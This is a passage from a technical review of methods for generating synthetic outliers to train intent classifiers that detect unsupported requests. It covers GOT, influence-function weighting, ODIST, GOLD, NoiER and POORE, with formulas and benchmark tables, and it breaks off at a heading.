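In July 2021, Ouyang and colleagues released GOT, which changes the same kind of word as OutFlip. OutFlip represents each word by a fixed vector, while GOT chooses words with language models, which estimate how likely a word is in a given context. OutFlip also uses its own classifier to decide whether to accept a finished sentence. GOT instead estimates whether each new sentence would help or hurt the classifier, and gives the harmful ones less weight in training rather than discarding them.

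GOT has three modules, which locate the class word, generate the altered sentence and weight it. Ouyang and colleagues' published code runs each module as a separate script and uses two pretrained language models. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, and BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides.

### Finding the class word

"How much did I spend this week" is a request for the user's spending history, and the locating module has to work out that "spend" is the word that makes it one. It compares how likely a word is in requests of that class with how likely it is when the class is unknown. In schematic form, the score of a word $w$ for the class $y$ is

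$$S(w, y) = \log p(w \mid \text{context}, y) - \log p(w \mid \text{context})$$

Suppose "spend" has a probability of 0.20 in this position when the class is spending history and 0.01 when the class is unknown (the probabilities in this example and the next are invented). The ratio is 20, so the score is about 3.0. "Week" might have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, for a score of 0.18. People mention weeks in many kinds of requests, so the word does little to identify spending-history requests.

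OutFlip instead masks the word and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. The two measures can give different results when a sentence has two words that both indicate its class. Masking either one may barely change the prediction, because the other still indicates the class, but a score based on word frequencies would rank both highly.

Coincidences in the training data can mislead GOT, as they can mislead OutFlip. If most requests for one intent happen to mention the same city, its name is more likely in that class than elsewhere, and a language model trained on the same few sentences has no obvious way to distinguish it from words that do determine the class.

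### Choosing a replacement

The generating module needs a word that makes sense in "How much did I … this week" but is unlikely to appear there in any request the assistant supports. Its score therefore rewards a candidate for fitting the context and penalises it for being typical of the known classes. Schematically, for a candidate $c$,

$$Q(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{context}) - \log p_{\text{known}}(c)$$

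where $p_{\text{known}}$ is the word's probability in known-class text. "Pay" fits the sentence well, with a probability of perhaps 0.05, but it is almost as common in the known classes, at 0.04, so it scores only 0.22. "Drink", one of GOT's actual replacements, fits a little less well, at 0.02, but is much rarer in the known classes, at 0.0002, and scores 4.6.

The main improvement over OutFlip is that the replacement words fit their context. Neither OutFlip's similarity ceiling nor its gradient estimate checks whether a person might say the new sentence.

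The second part of the score treats a word's rarity in the known classes as evidence that the word does not belong there. This is unreliable because CLINC150 has only 100 training requests per intent, so many ordinary ways of asking for a supported service never appear in them. A synonym that the crowd workers happened not to use scores highly because it fits the context and is rare in the training text, and swapping it in produces a false outlier.

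Two of the published examples seem to be errors of this kind. In one, GOT changed "benefits" to "services" and left the intent unchanged. In another, it turned a question about the "reminder list" into "what's on the agenda list". CLINC150 has classes for reminders, calendars and to-do lists, according to the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. The altered question arguably still belongs to the reminder class, and if not, it probably belongs to the calendar or to-do list class. The weighting module has to deal with such cases.

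### Estimating the effect of one training example

The most direct way to find out whether a synthetic outlier is harmful is to train the classifier with and without it and compare the results on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training). Testing thousands of outliers this way would take thousands of training runs. Influence functions estimate each outlier's effect from a single trained classifier.

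Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from statistics into modern machine learning. It starts by giving one training example $z$ slightly more weight and asking which way the classifier's parameters would move. The answer depends on the example's gradient, which gives the direction in which its own loss rises fastest, and on how strongly the rest of the training data resists movement in that direction. From the shift in the parameters, the method then estimates the change in the loss on validation data:

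$$\phi(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the example, and $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the validation data. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves in every direction. The example is harmful if $\phi$ is positive, because giving it more weight would raise the validation loss, and helpful if $\phi$ is negative.

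The curvature of the training loss can change whether an example counts as helpful or harmful. Suppose a classifier has two parameters, the validation gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and the example's gradient is (0.4, 0.3). Their dot product is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05, so without the Hessian, $\phi$ would be −0.05 and the example would look helpful. But if the training loss has curvature 2 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so $\phi$ is +0.02 and the example is harmful. The example moves the second parameter further than the first because the training loss is flatter along the second.

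Koh and Liang found the same effect in classifiers of handwritten digits. When they left out the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, though many were harmful.

The base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have around 12 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building this matrix by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the validation gradient, refining the estimate with one randomly drawn training example at a time. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Scoring an example then requires only its gradient and a dot product. Ouyang and colleagues use this estimate in GOT.

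Synthetic examples need one more step because they are not yet in the training data. Yang, Malaviya and colleagues (2020) had already worked out this step for machine-written quiz questions in *Generative Data Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*. They treat a new question as a training example with weight zero, so adding it to a set of $N$ examples amounts to raising its weight by $1/N$. The validation loss is then expected to change by $\phi/N$, and their filter discards every question for which this change is positive.

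The influence filter's measured benefit was small, and most of the improvement came from having more training data. Averaged over four benchmarks, the score was 74.2 without synthetic questions, 75.6 with a random selection and 75.8 with the filter. Compared with random selection, the filter raised the score by 0.7 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on another, made no difference on the third and lowered it by 0.1 on the fourth. Choosing questions with a varied vocabulary also gave an average of 75.8, and combining the two methods gave 76.2.

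### How far to trust the estimate

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. Koh and Liang argued that the estimates are still useful. They removed individual training images, retrained, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. The two matched closely for a linear classifier of digits. Koh and Liang also ran this check on a small convolutional network.

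In later experiments on image datasets, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended on the amount of regularisation and the choice of test examples. BERT is much closer in size to the very deep and wide networks than to the shallow ones, though it has a different architecture.

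A recent test on language models gives partial support. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without all the sentences that contained chosen grammatical constructions or facts, to check whether influence functions identify the sentences that taught a model each one. The highly ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact itself. The models were GPT-2-type and learned from general text, so the result applies only loosely to a fine-tuned intent classifier.

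Sindlinger and colleagues also list theoretical objections. One that applies directly to word substitution is that influence functions estimate the effect of one example at a time and can miss the effect of a group. A program that replaces "spend" in many training requests produces many similar sentences. Each may have little effect on its own, but together they may teach the classifier to reject a whole way of talking about money.

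### Turning influence into a weight

GOT converts the influence value of each synthetic outlier $x'$ into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha(x') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(\dfrac{\gamma\,\phi(x')}{\max\phi - \min\phi}\right)}$$

The denominator inside the exponential is the range between the lowest and highest influence values, so only an example's position relative to that range matters. The constant $\gamma$, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 20, controls how steeply the weight falls as the estimated harm increases.

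| Influence, as a share of the range | Exponent | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −25% (helpful) | −5 | 0.99 |
| −10% | −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 (no estimated effect) | 0 | 0.50 |
| +10% | 2 | 0.12 |
| +25% (harmful) | 5 | 0.01 |

An example with no estimated influence gets a weight of 0.5, not 1. With $\gamma$ at 20, the weighting is close to a hard filter for strongly harmful sentences, and weights change gradually only when the estimated influence is near zero.

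The formula comes from *Less Is Better* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which used it as the probability of keeping an ordinary training example. Wang and colleagues preferred this gradual filter to a hard one, which drops every example with positive influence, because the hard filter relies too much on one validation set. On the 20 Newsgroups texts, the two filters gave almost the same loss on fresh test data (0.5072 for the hard filter and 0.5075 for the gradual one), and both beat training on everything (0.5130). On a large set of advertising clicks, the hard filter raised the loss from 0.4499 to 0.5736, while the gradual one lowered it slightly, to 0.4486. All these experiments used logistic regression, for which influence functions are most reliable, so they are weak evidence of how well the formula works with BERT.

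Dividing by the range also makes every weight depend on the two most extreme examples. The false outlier made by changing "benefits" to "services" received a weight of 0.19, which by the formula implies an influence of about +7% of the range. If a single, more extreme example had doubled the range, the same influence would have given a weight of 0.33.

### Where the weights enter the loss

The classifier trains on the weighted sentences with the energy margin loss of Liu and colleagues, in which a high energy marks an outlier. With GOT's weights, the full loss is

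$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\alpha(x')\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]\Big)$$

Ouyang and colleagues set $m_{\text{in}}$ to −8, $m_{\text{out}}$ to −5 and $\lambda$ to 0.1. An outlier at −7 is 2 below its margin, so its penalty is 4 before weighting. A weight of 0.19 reduces the penalty to 0.76, and a weight of 0.78 reduces it to 3.12.

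Liu and colleagues also tried a loss with a single margin, which requires only that outliers have an energy a fixed amount higher than known-class inputs. With this loss, the gap could become stable while the energies themselves kept drifting. Using a separate margin for each kind of input also fixes the energy levels, and it made training steadier. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing these margins by starting from the average energy that the trained network already gives each kind of input. If the margin for known-class inputs is too demanding, the network becomes hard to optimise and detection gets worse.

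The margins also filter out synthetic outliers that are too odd to be useful. A nonsensical sentence that already has an energy above −5 adds nothing to the loss, whatever its weight. The weights matter for lower-energy sentences that the classifier still scores as familiar, which include both the best near outliers and the false ones.

The damage that a false outlier can do follows from a result in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). For a network flexible enough to treat every input separately, the energy that minimises the margin loss is

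$$E^*(x) = m_{\text{out}} - p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})$$

where $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that a training text like $x$ comes from the known classes and not from the outliers. With GOT's margins, this is $-5 - 3p$. Text that occurs only in the known classes ends up at −8, and text that occurs only among the outliers ends up at −5.

Suppose a wording is equally common in real requests and in false outliers. Without weights, $p$ is one half and the energy settles at −6.5, halfway between the two margins. A weight of 0.19 on the false outliers raises $p$ to 1/1.19, or 0.84, and the energy settles at −7.5, much closer to the energy of a normal request. A weight of 0.78 gives −6.7, which is almost as bad as no weighting.

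Such errors also raise FPR95. The detector must accept 95% of known-class requests. If false outliers have raised the energy of some of those requests, the threshold must be more lenient, so the detector also accepts more real outliers.

### A low weight and a high one

GOT gave the "services" sentence a low weight of 0.19, as intended for a false outlier. But it gave "what's on the agenda list" a weight of 0.78. That weight corresponds to an estimated influence of about −6% of the range, so the method rated the sentence as a helpful outlier.

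The reason may be that the validation data contain requests from the known classes but no outliers, so the influence value estimates whether a synthetic sentence would make the classifier worse at handling requests from those classes. It does not measure whether the sentence is really an outlier or whether training on it improves outlier detection. This explanation is an inference from how GOT computes the weights, and no experiment tested it directly.

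Worse performance on known-class requests is a reasonable warning sign, because training the classifier to reject a supported request often makes it worse at similar ones. But the harm shows up only if the validation data contains sufficiently similar requests. If none of the 20 validation requests for the intent asks about a reminder list in words close to "agenda", the false outlier can look harmless or even useful. The generating module makes this more likely by favouring words that are rare in the known classes, since those words will usually be rare in the validation requests too.

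The opposite error is also possible. "How much did I drink this week" shares six of its seven words with a real spending question, so raising its energy probably raises the energy of nearby spending questions a little, at least until the classifier learns to distinguish the verbs. Its influence could therefore be positive and its weight low, even though it is the kind of near outlier that GOT is meant to produce. A sentence unlike any request would have almost no influence and get a weight of about 0.5.

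Adding real outliers to the validation data, if a developer has some, would let the influence value reflect detection as well.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Ouyang and colleagues tested GOT on CLINC150 and SNIPS and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds. The table gives FPR95 as a fraction. All four rows use the energy score, and the Wikipedia result is for CLINC150 only.

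| Outliers used in training | CLINC150 | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.497 |
| GOT's sentences, unweighted | 0.123 | 0.083 |
| GOT's sentences, weighted | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.170 | – |

On CLINC150, GOT lowered the share of wrongly accepted outliers by 2.9 percentage points. Training on the altered sentences accounts for 2.0 of those points and weighting them for 0.9, a little under a third. On SNIPS, the share fell by 45.8 points, with the sentences accounting for 41.4 and the weights for 4.4, about a tenth. Most of the improvement on both datasets therefore came from training on the altered sentences, as it did for Yang and colleagues' quiz questions.

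The weights look more important on SNIPS when their effect is measured as a share of the remaining errors. They removed more than half of the remaining false acceptances there, but only 7% on CLINC150.

Both differences amount to a small number of requests. CLINC150 has 1,000 test outliers, so the 0.9-point difference is nine requests. A rate near 12% on 1,000 requests has a sampling error of about one point. Comparing two classifiers on the same requests reduces that uncertainty, and averaging over five seeds reduces the noise from training, but neither shows that the gain would hold for a new set of outliers. SNIPS has about 100 test requests per class, so the 4.4-point difference is four or five requests per held-out class.

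The comparison may also mix two effects. A sentence with no estimated influence has a weight of 0.5 in the weighted version and 1 in the unweighted one. Unless the weights are rescaled afterwards, weighting therefore reduces the outliers' total effect on training as well as redistributing it. In the example of a wording shared equally by real requests and false outliers, giving every outlier a weight of 0.5 would lower the energy from −6.5 to −7.0 without identifying any false outliers. Training with the same average weight on every sentence would separate the two effects.

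Ouyang and colleagues tested sensitivity to the loss weight $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ scales the terms for known-class text and for outliers together. Changing it alters how much weight the margins get relative to ordinary classification, but not the balance between the two terms. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues had used for images.

The large gain on SNIPS also calls for some caution because the detector trained without synthetic outliers accepted half of the unknown requests. A classifier can tell the seven SNIPS intents apart from a few obvious cues, without using the rest of the sentence. Training on sentences with one important word changed would make it use more of the wording. That could explain why the synthetic outliers helped so much more on SNIPS than on CLINC150, where telling 150 intents apart already depends closely on individual words.

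### Wikipedia sentences as training outliers

The last row of the table is evidence that the altered sentences themselves help. FPR95 on CLINC150 was 0.143 with no training outliers and 0.170 with Wikipedia sentences as the outliers, so the classifier accepted about 27 more outliers per thousand. Larson and colleagues had collected the Wikipedia sentences, and in their comparison BERT also caught fewer outliers with them.

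The formula for the optimal energy may explain why encyclopedia text does harm rather than simply failing to help. One of CLINC150's outliers is "how are my sports teams doing". A short, informal question like this might be 100 times as likely to appear among the supported requests as among Wikipedia sentences. In that case $p$ is 0.99 and the optimal energy is −7.97, almost the same as for a supported request. The classifier only needs to distinguish requests from encyclopedia prose, and the margin loss then pushes the energy of everything that looks like a request towards −8. This may shrink any earlier difference in energy between supported and unsupported requests.

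GOT's sentences make that shortcut much harder because they have the length, tone and most of the words of real requests. Ouyang and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues in support of such near outliers. The Wikipedia result does not necessarily contradict the success Hendrycks and colleagues had with the same kind of text. Many of their test outliers were entirely different kinds of text from the task's own, and a classifier that recognises the task's style needs to learn little more to detect them.

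## Replacing phrases and sentences, then checking them with other models, 2021

OutFlip and GOT each replace one word, so they depend on finding the word that indicates the sentence's class. *ODIST* (Shu, Benajiba and colleagues, November 2021) avoids that search by replacing every phrase of a sentence in turn, then using a second model to sort the results.

Shu and colleagues chose to replace phrases because other edits produce fewer real outliers. Reordering or paraphrasing a request mostly leaves it in its class, and deleting or replacing single words changes the class less often than replacing a phrase does. Even with phrase replacement, only about a third of the results in their worked example seem to fall outside the class.

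Longer replacements also bring new vocabulary into training. Shu and colleagues give the example of a fruit classifier trained only on red cherries and yellow bananas. It did not need to learn a feature for blue, so it represents a blueberry as if it were red or yellow. Training on something blue would help, even if it were not a blueberry.

### Four steps on a restaurant request

The worked example starts from "can you make a reservation at the restaurant for tomorrow?", which belongs to the class of restaurant reservations. ODIST splits it into four phrases and masks each in turn, producing four sentences with one gap each. BART, a pretrained language model that repairs damaged text, then fills each gap in three ways and can use several words to do so. The table shows some of the twelve results.

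| Masked phrase | Examples of BART's output |
|---|---|
| can you | "Did you make a reservation at the restaurant for tomorrow" |
| make a reservation | "can you please set up a table at the restaurant"; "can you tell us what you are eating at" |
| at the restaurant | "can you make a reservation at the hotel for tomorrow" |
| for tomorrow | "can you make a reservation at the restaurant?" |

"Set up a table" is the same request in other words, and leaving out the day does not change the class either. The hotel sentence is a different request. Some outputs break off mid-sentence, like the one ending in "eating at".

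In the fourth step, another copy of BART, fine-tuned to compare the meanings of two sentences, checks each result against the original. ODIST keeps the result as a synthetic outlier only if this model labels the pair a contradiction.

### What the contradiction filter tests

The comparison task is called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. ODIST's filter learned the task from MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one that was definitely correct about the same situation, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect, which served as the contradiction.

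This definition has little to do with classes. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) discusses two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. If both describe the same event, this one changed detail is enough to make them contradict each other, but any topic classifier would put them in the same class.

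The same thing happens with requests. In their 2022 work on soft labels, Lang and colleagues ran ODIST's method on CLINC150 and printed some of its output. The method changed "Transfer $500 from my checking to my savings" to "transfer $50 from my checking to my savings". The amounts conflict, so the filter could reasonably label the pair a contradiction, but the new sentence is still a transfer request. The method also changed a question about how to say "please" in Arabic to the same question about Spanish, which a translation service would still have to answer. Training on either sentence as an outlier teaches the classifier to reject a request it supports.

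The filter can also make the opposite error and discard a good outlier. "Can you tell me the dress code at the restaurant for tomorrow" (an invented example) would be a good near outlier for an assistant that only takes bookings. But a customer can want both to book a table and to know the dress code, so the pair is neutral and the filter would discard it.

ODIST applies the filter to requests, which are neither true nor false, so the definitions fit them loosely. Its pairs also share most of their words, whereas Williams and colleagues found that only 1.2% of MultiNLI's pairs differ by adding, replacing or moving a single word. Accuracy on MultiNLI's ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on two nearly identical requests.

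Lang and colleagues had crowd workers check 1,000 of ODIST's synthetic outliers, and up to 39% still expressed a known intent. Choi and colleagues had found that 7% of OutFlip's output was mislabeled. The judges and datasets differed, but the gap is large, and ODIST has no step that checks for the class word.

The errors on StackOverflow show that results depend heavily on how a dataset defines its classes. Each StackOverflow class is a technology, so "Can Scala get corporate backing?" still fits its label. A more successful rewrite turned a programming question about the Spring framework into "Creating Your Own Home in Spring".

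### Few false rejections, many missed outliers

Shu and colleagues trained BERT with a reject class that held all the synthetic outliers. On CLINC150, with 25% of the classes known, they compared ways of making these outliers. Precision, recall and F1 in the table are for the outliers alone.

| Training outliers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced phrases, filtered | 99.52 | 37.53 | 53.93 |
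| Replaced phrases, unfiltered | 98.43 | 33.95 | 50.48 |
| Half the words deleted | 98.51 | 7.26 | 13.52 |
| Half the words reordered | 96.61 | 5.00 | 9.50 |
| Replaced phrases, filtered, with learned class boundaries | 97.15 | 90.00 | 93.42 |

Replacing phrases improves F1 much more than filtering does. Unfiltered phrase replacement scores 37 points higher than deletion, and filtering adds another 3.5. Sentences made by deletion or reordering contain no new words and often keep the class words, so the classifier learns almost nothing from them about requests for other services.

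High precision with low recall means the classifier rejects few requests but is nearly always right when it does. Shu and colleagues conclude that the synthetic outliers lack variety, because each keeps most of its source sentence and BART fills the gap with likely words. A classifier trained on them can learn to reject a hotel booking worded like a restaurant booking. But its training data includes nothing like a request for a joke, which may be one of the many held-out classes in the test.

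The mix of training data may contribute. Each batch of 128 sentences contained about the same number from every class, so with 38 known classes only three or four were synthetic outliers. Shu and colleagues say this is why precision stays high even without the filter, since bad examples have little weight beside correctly labelled requests. The same small share could make the classifier assign too few requests to its reject class, where about 80% of the test requests belong.

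### What the learned boundaries add

The jump to 93.42 comes from a technique that needs no outliers. In *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) train an ordinary classifier and average the sentence vectors of each known class to find its centre. They then draw a sphere around each centre and learn its radius, which grows when training sentences fall outside the sphere and shrinks when they fall inside. At test time, a request outside every sphere is treated as an outlier. ODIST adds one more sphere for the synthetic outliers, and rejects a request if it falls outside all the spheres or if the classifier assigns it to the synthetic class.

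The boundaries alone reached an F1 of 91.84 in this setting, so the synthetic outliers added only 1.58 points. That gain is weak evidence by itself, because ODIST's score had a standard deviation of 1.39 over five random seeds. The results across all nine tests, which covered three datasets with three shares of known classes each, are more convincing. ODIST beat the boundaries alone on outliers in every test, by 1.4 to 5.5 points.

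How a system decides what counts as an outlier can matter more than whether it trains on outliers. When Lang and colleagues ran GOT's code in the same setting, it scored 79.45, well below what the boundaries scored without synthetic outliers, even though GOT used 100 real outliers to choose its threshold.

Poor outliers can also cancel the benefit of the boundaries. Lang and colleagues kept the classifier and boundaries the same and changed only the source of the outliers. Sentences from unrelated text gave an F1 of 48.81, and sentences from Zheng and colleagues' generator gave 24.25. Mixing the vectors of requests from two known classes, without writing any text, gave 93.34, almost the same as ODIST. In 2025, *DROID* still made outliers by mixing vectors, and it added about as many sentences from a question-answering dataset.

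### Why precision falls as more classes are known

ODIST's filter compares a new sentence only with its source, so it cannot detect when the sentence has moved into another known class. The hotel booking is an example, because CLINC150 has a class for hotel reservations. The sentence is a good outlier if the assistant supports restaurants but not hotels, and a false one if it supports both. The chance that a second given class is also known is about one in four when 25% of the classes are known, and about three in four when 75% are. OutFlip's check by the classifier itself missed the same kind of error.

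Shu and colleagues use this to explain why precision on CLINC150 fell from 97.15 to 85.59 as the share of known classes rose. The explanation is reasonable, but the test also changes. When a class becomes known, its 30 test requests move from the outliers to the known side, while the dataset's own 1,200 outliers stay outliers. Even a classifier whose error rates stayed the same would therefore lose precision.

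The published scores are enough to separate the two effects. With 25% of the classes known, the test has 4,560 outliers and 1,140 known-class requests. A recall of 90% means about 4,104 correct rejections, and a precision of 97.15% then implies about 120 wrong rejections, or 10.6% of the known-class requests. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other settings.

| Classes known | Outliers among 5,700 test requests | Precision | Recall | Known-class requests wrongly rejected |
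|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4,560 | 97.15 | 90.00 | 10.6% |
| 50% | 3,450 | 92.63 | 88.70 | 10.8% |
| 75% | 2,340 | 85.59 | 86.14 | 10.1% |

The share of supported requests that ODIST wrongly rejects barely changes, so the changing mixture of the test explains essentially all of the fall in precision. If false outliers from neighbouring classes were doing more and more damage, this share should rise. By the same calculation, it rises from about 13% to 15% on Banking77 and from about 18% to 20% on StackOverflow, assuming test classes of equal size. These increases are consistent with the effect Shu and colleagues describe, but only if it is small.

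The calculation also shows that the boundaries make ODIST wrongly reject more supported requests. When 25% of the classes are known, it rejects only about 0.7% of supported requests without the boundaries and about 10% with them, but the boundaries also let it catch more than twice as many outliers.

### GOLD: starting from real outliers

Chen and Yu (2021) doubted that known-class sentences were the right starting point, because outliers come from a different distribution. Their method, GOLD, needs a seed set of real outliers, no larger than 1% of the known-class training data, and a large collection of other text, such as Quora questions or casual chat.

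For each seed, GOLD looks up the 24 most similar sentences in the other collection. For the seed "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?", one match is "Will it rain that day?" GOLD then replaces a randomly chosen user turn in the seed's conversation with the new sentence and leaves the assistant's turns unchanged. Replacing whole turns suits conversations, where a sentence can make sense by itself but not as a reply to the assistant's last question.

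GOLD then runs three existing detectors on each candidate and keeps it if at least two classify it as an outlier. The first detector uses the classifier's probabilities, the second measures the distance from known-class text, and the third runs the classifier several times with parts of the network switched off to check whether its outputs agree. GOLD then trains a new detector on the known-class data, the seeds and the accepted candidates.

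Chen and Yu tested GOLD on STAR and FLOW, two sets of conversations with task assistants, and on ROSTD, a set of single commands with outliers that people wrote for the purpose. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | STAR | FLOW | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven that train on no outliers | 0.800 | 0.722 | 0.982 |
| GOLD | 0.868 | 0.802 | 0.999 |
| Trained on all the real outliers | 0.987 | 0.893 | 1.000 |

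GOLD closes only part of the gap to a detector trained on plenty of real outliers. When it catches 95% of the outliers on STAR, it raises a false alarm on 56% of supported turns, compared with 72% for the best of the seven other methods. Its advantage over them comes partly from the seeds, which they did not train on, although Chen and Yu found that adding synthetic examples worked better than using the seeds alone.

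The vote made a large difference, unlike ODIST's filter. With Quora questions as the source, removing the vote reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.389 to 0.249 on STAR, from 0.317 to 0.255 on FLOW and from 0.988 to 0.931 on ROSTD. (The paper's caption calls these AUROC, but they agree with its precision-recall figures.) Chen and Yu attribute the drop on STAR to overlap between the Quora questions and topics the assistant supports. A detector trained without outliers scored 0.318 on STAR, so training on the unfiltered examples was worse than training on none.

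Halving the seed set hurt performance even more. The score on STAR fell to 0.198, even though Chen and Yu doubled the number of matches per seed to keep the amount of synthetic data the same. Evidently, more variations on each real outlier don't make up for having fewer real outliers. Using very close matches didn't help either. Searching for paraphrases of the seeds gave an AUROC of 0.854 on STAR, about the same as picking sentences at random (0.853), possibly because near-copies lead the detector to overfit.

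The source collection has to be neither too distant nor too close. Medical questions reduced the precision-recall score on STAR to 0.272, and unlabelled turns from STAR itself reduced it to 0.219. Many of those turns are supported requests, so a mistaken vote makes them false outliers.

One of the vote's three members, the detector that switches off parts of the network, performs close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 on all three datasets. It still decides the outcome when the other two disagree. The vote also favours candidates that existing detectors already find unfamiliar. OutFlip keeps sentences because the classifier wrongly accepts them, and GOLD's detectors would tend to vote such sentences out. The detectors can also agree on a wrong label, because all three were trained only on known-class text and may make the same mistakes, such as treating an unusually worded supported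 request as an outlier.

### NoiER: noise without a filter

Jang and Lukasiewicz made outliers without a second model. Their method, NoiER, damages training sentences by deleting words, reordering them or replacing them with random strings of letters and digits. It picks one of the three at random for each sentence and uses the damaged sentences for outlier exposure.

With the best kind of noise for each dataset, the method raised detection AUROC from 0.77 to 0.93 on news topics, from 0.60 to 0.80 on fake-news headlines and from 0.42 to 0.93 on tweets about Covid-19. F1 on the known classes fell by about 0.6 to 1.4 points. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

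The best kind of noise depended on text length. The table gives AUROC on validation data, with the average length in the column headings.

| Noise | News topics, 10 tokens | Fake news, 17 tokens | Tweets, 42 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Reordering only | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Random strings only | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Jang and Lukasiewicz adjusted the amount of noise for each dataset, and short texts got little. NoiER deletes each word of a news headline with 5% probability and each word of a tweet with 40% probability. One deletion turned "HP shares tumble on profit news" into "HP shares tumble profit news", which is still plainly a business headline, so training the classifier to be unsure about it does harm. Random strings at least add something from outside the sentence. Jang and Lukasiewicz recommend leaving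 out deletion and reordering when a dataset has many short sentences. Assistant requests are short, averaging 8.3 words in CLINC150, which fits the very low recall that Shu and colleagues measured for deletion and reordering.

Reordering is also a doubtful source of outliers because learning to reject jumbled word order does not help a classifier recognise a well-formed request for an unsupported service. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) built nonsense texts by shuffling together the words of all the headlines in a news category. Eight detectors that train on no outliers had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.68 on the nonsense from known categories. The classifier accepts such text because it still contains the class words. Training on scrambled text might repair this weakness.

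NoiER does not check individual sentences. Its only protection against false outliers is the noise level, which is the same for a whole dataset, so one headline may lose "on" while another loses the word that determines its topic. Choosing that level also requires some outliers, because Jang and Lukasiewicz tuned it with a measure that compares predictions on known-class text with predictions on outliers. Their test outliers came from entirely different datasets, such as tweets for a classifier of headlines. The gains are therefore evidence about far outliers, the only kind for which Zheng and colleagues' random word replacement had helped on the Bixby requests.

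## Masking words instead of choosing replacements, 2022–2023

OutFlip, GOT and ODIST all search for new words that change what a sentence asks for. Two later methods mask words instead. POORE, which Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin released in October 2022 in *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models*, keeps a sentence's keywords and masks the context around them. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, July 2023) does the reverse, masking the words that receive the most attention, meaning the largest weights when the model combines the words into a single vector for the sentence.

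Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with a slightly ungrammatical film review. Each set of dots in the table stands for one masked word. The POORE row is an invented example of POORE applied to the same review.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The cast is fantastic, and it is very impressive movie. |
| POORE | … cast … fantastic … … is … impressive … |
| Pseudo Outlier Exposure, one mask | The cast is … and it is very impressive movie. |
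| Two masks | The cast is … and it is very … movie. |
| Three masks | The cast is … and it is … … movie. |

A person can still tell that the POORE version is praise. The version with three masks is recognisably a film review, but it no longer shows whether the reviewer liked the film.

### Why POORE keeps the keywords

POORE builds on MASKER, an earlier method from Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), who argued that fine-tuned classifiers rely on a few keywords and ignore the rest of the text. If most training texts about the company Apple contain its name, the classifier may also accept "I ate an apple this morning" as a text about the company. Baran and colleagues later found a similar weakness using shuffled headlines.

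MASKER adds two tasks to ordinary training. In the first, the model recovers masked keywords from their context. In the second, MASKER masks random context words and uses the resulting fragments for outlier exposure. Moon and colleagues tested both on Amazon reviews with a quarter of the 50 product classes known. AUROC was 80.6% for the ordinary classifier, 83.3% with the first task, 82.6% with the second and 85.5% with both.

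Many of these fragments are false outliers by the usual test of meaning. Moon and colleagues argue that the fragments are too unrealistic for training on them to damage predictions on whole texts, and accuracy on the known classes did stay at about 85%.

POORE keeps the keyword-recovery task but changes what happens to the fragments. If $h(x)$ is the model's vector for a sentence and $\tilde{x}$ is the copy with masked context, the new loss is

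$$L_{\text{POORE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert h(x)-h(\tilde{x})\rVert$$

Training lowers this loss by moving each copy away from its original. The loss has no lower limit because the two vectors can always move further apart, so its weight in training matters a great deal. It separates a copy only from its own original, so the copy can still end up near another known class.

### Mahalanobis distance

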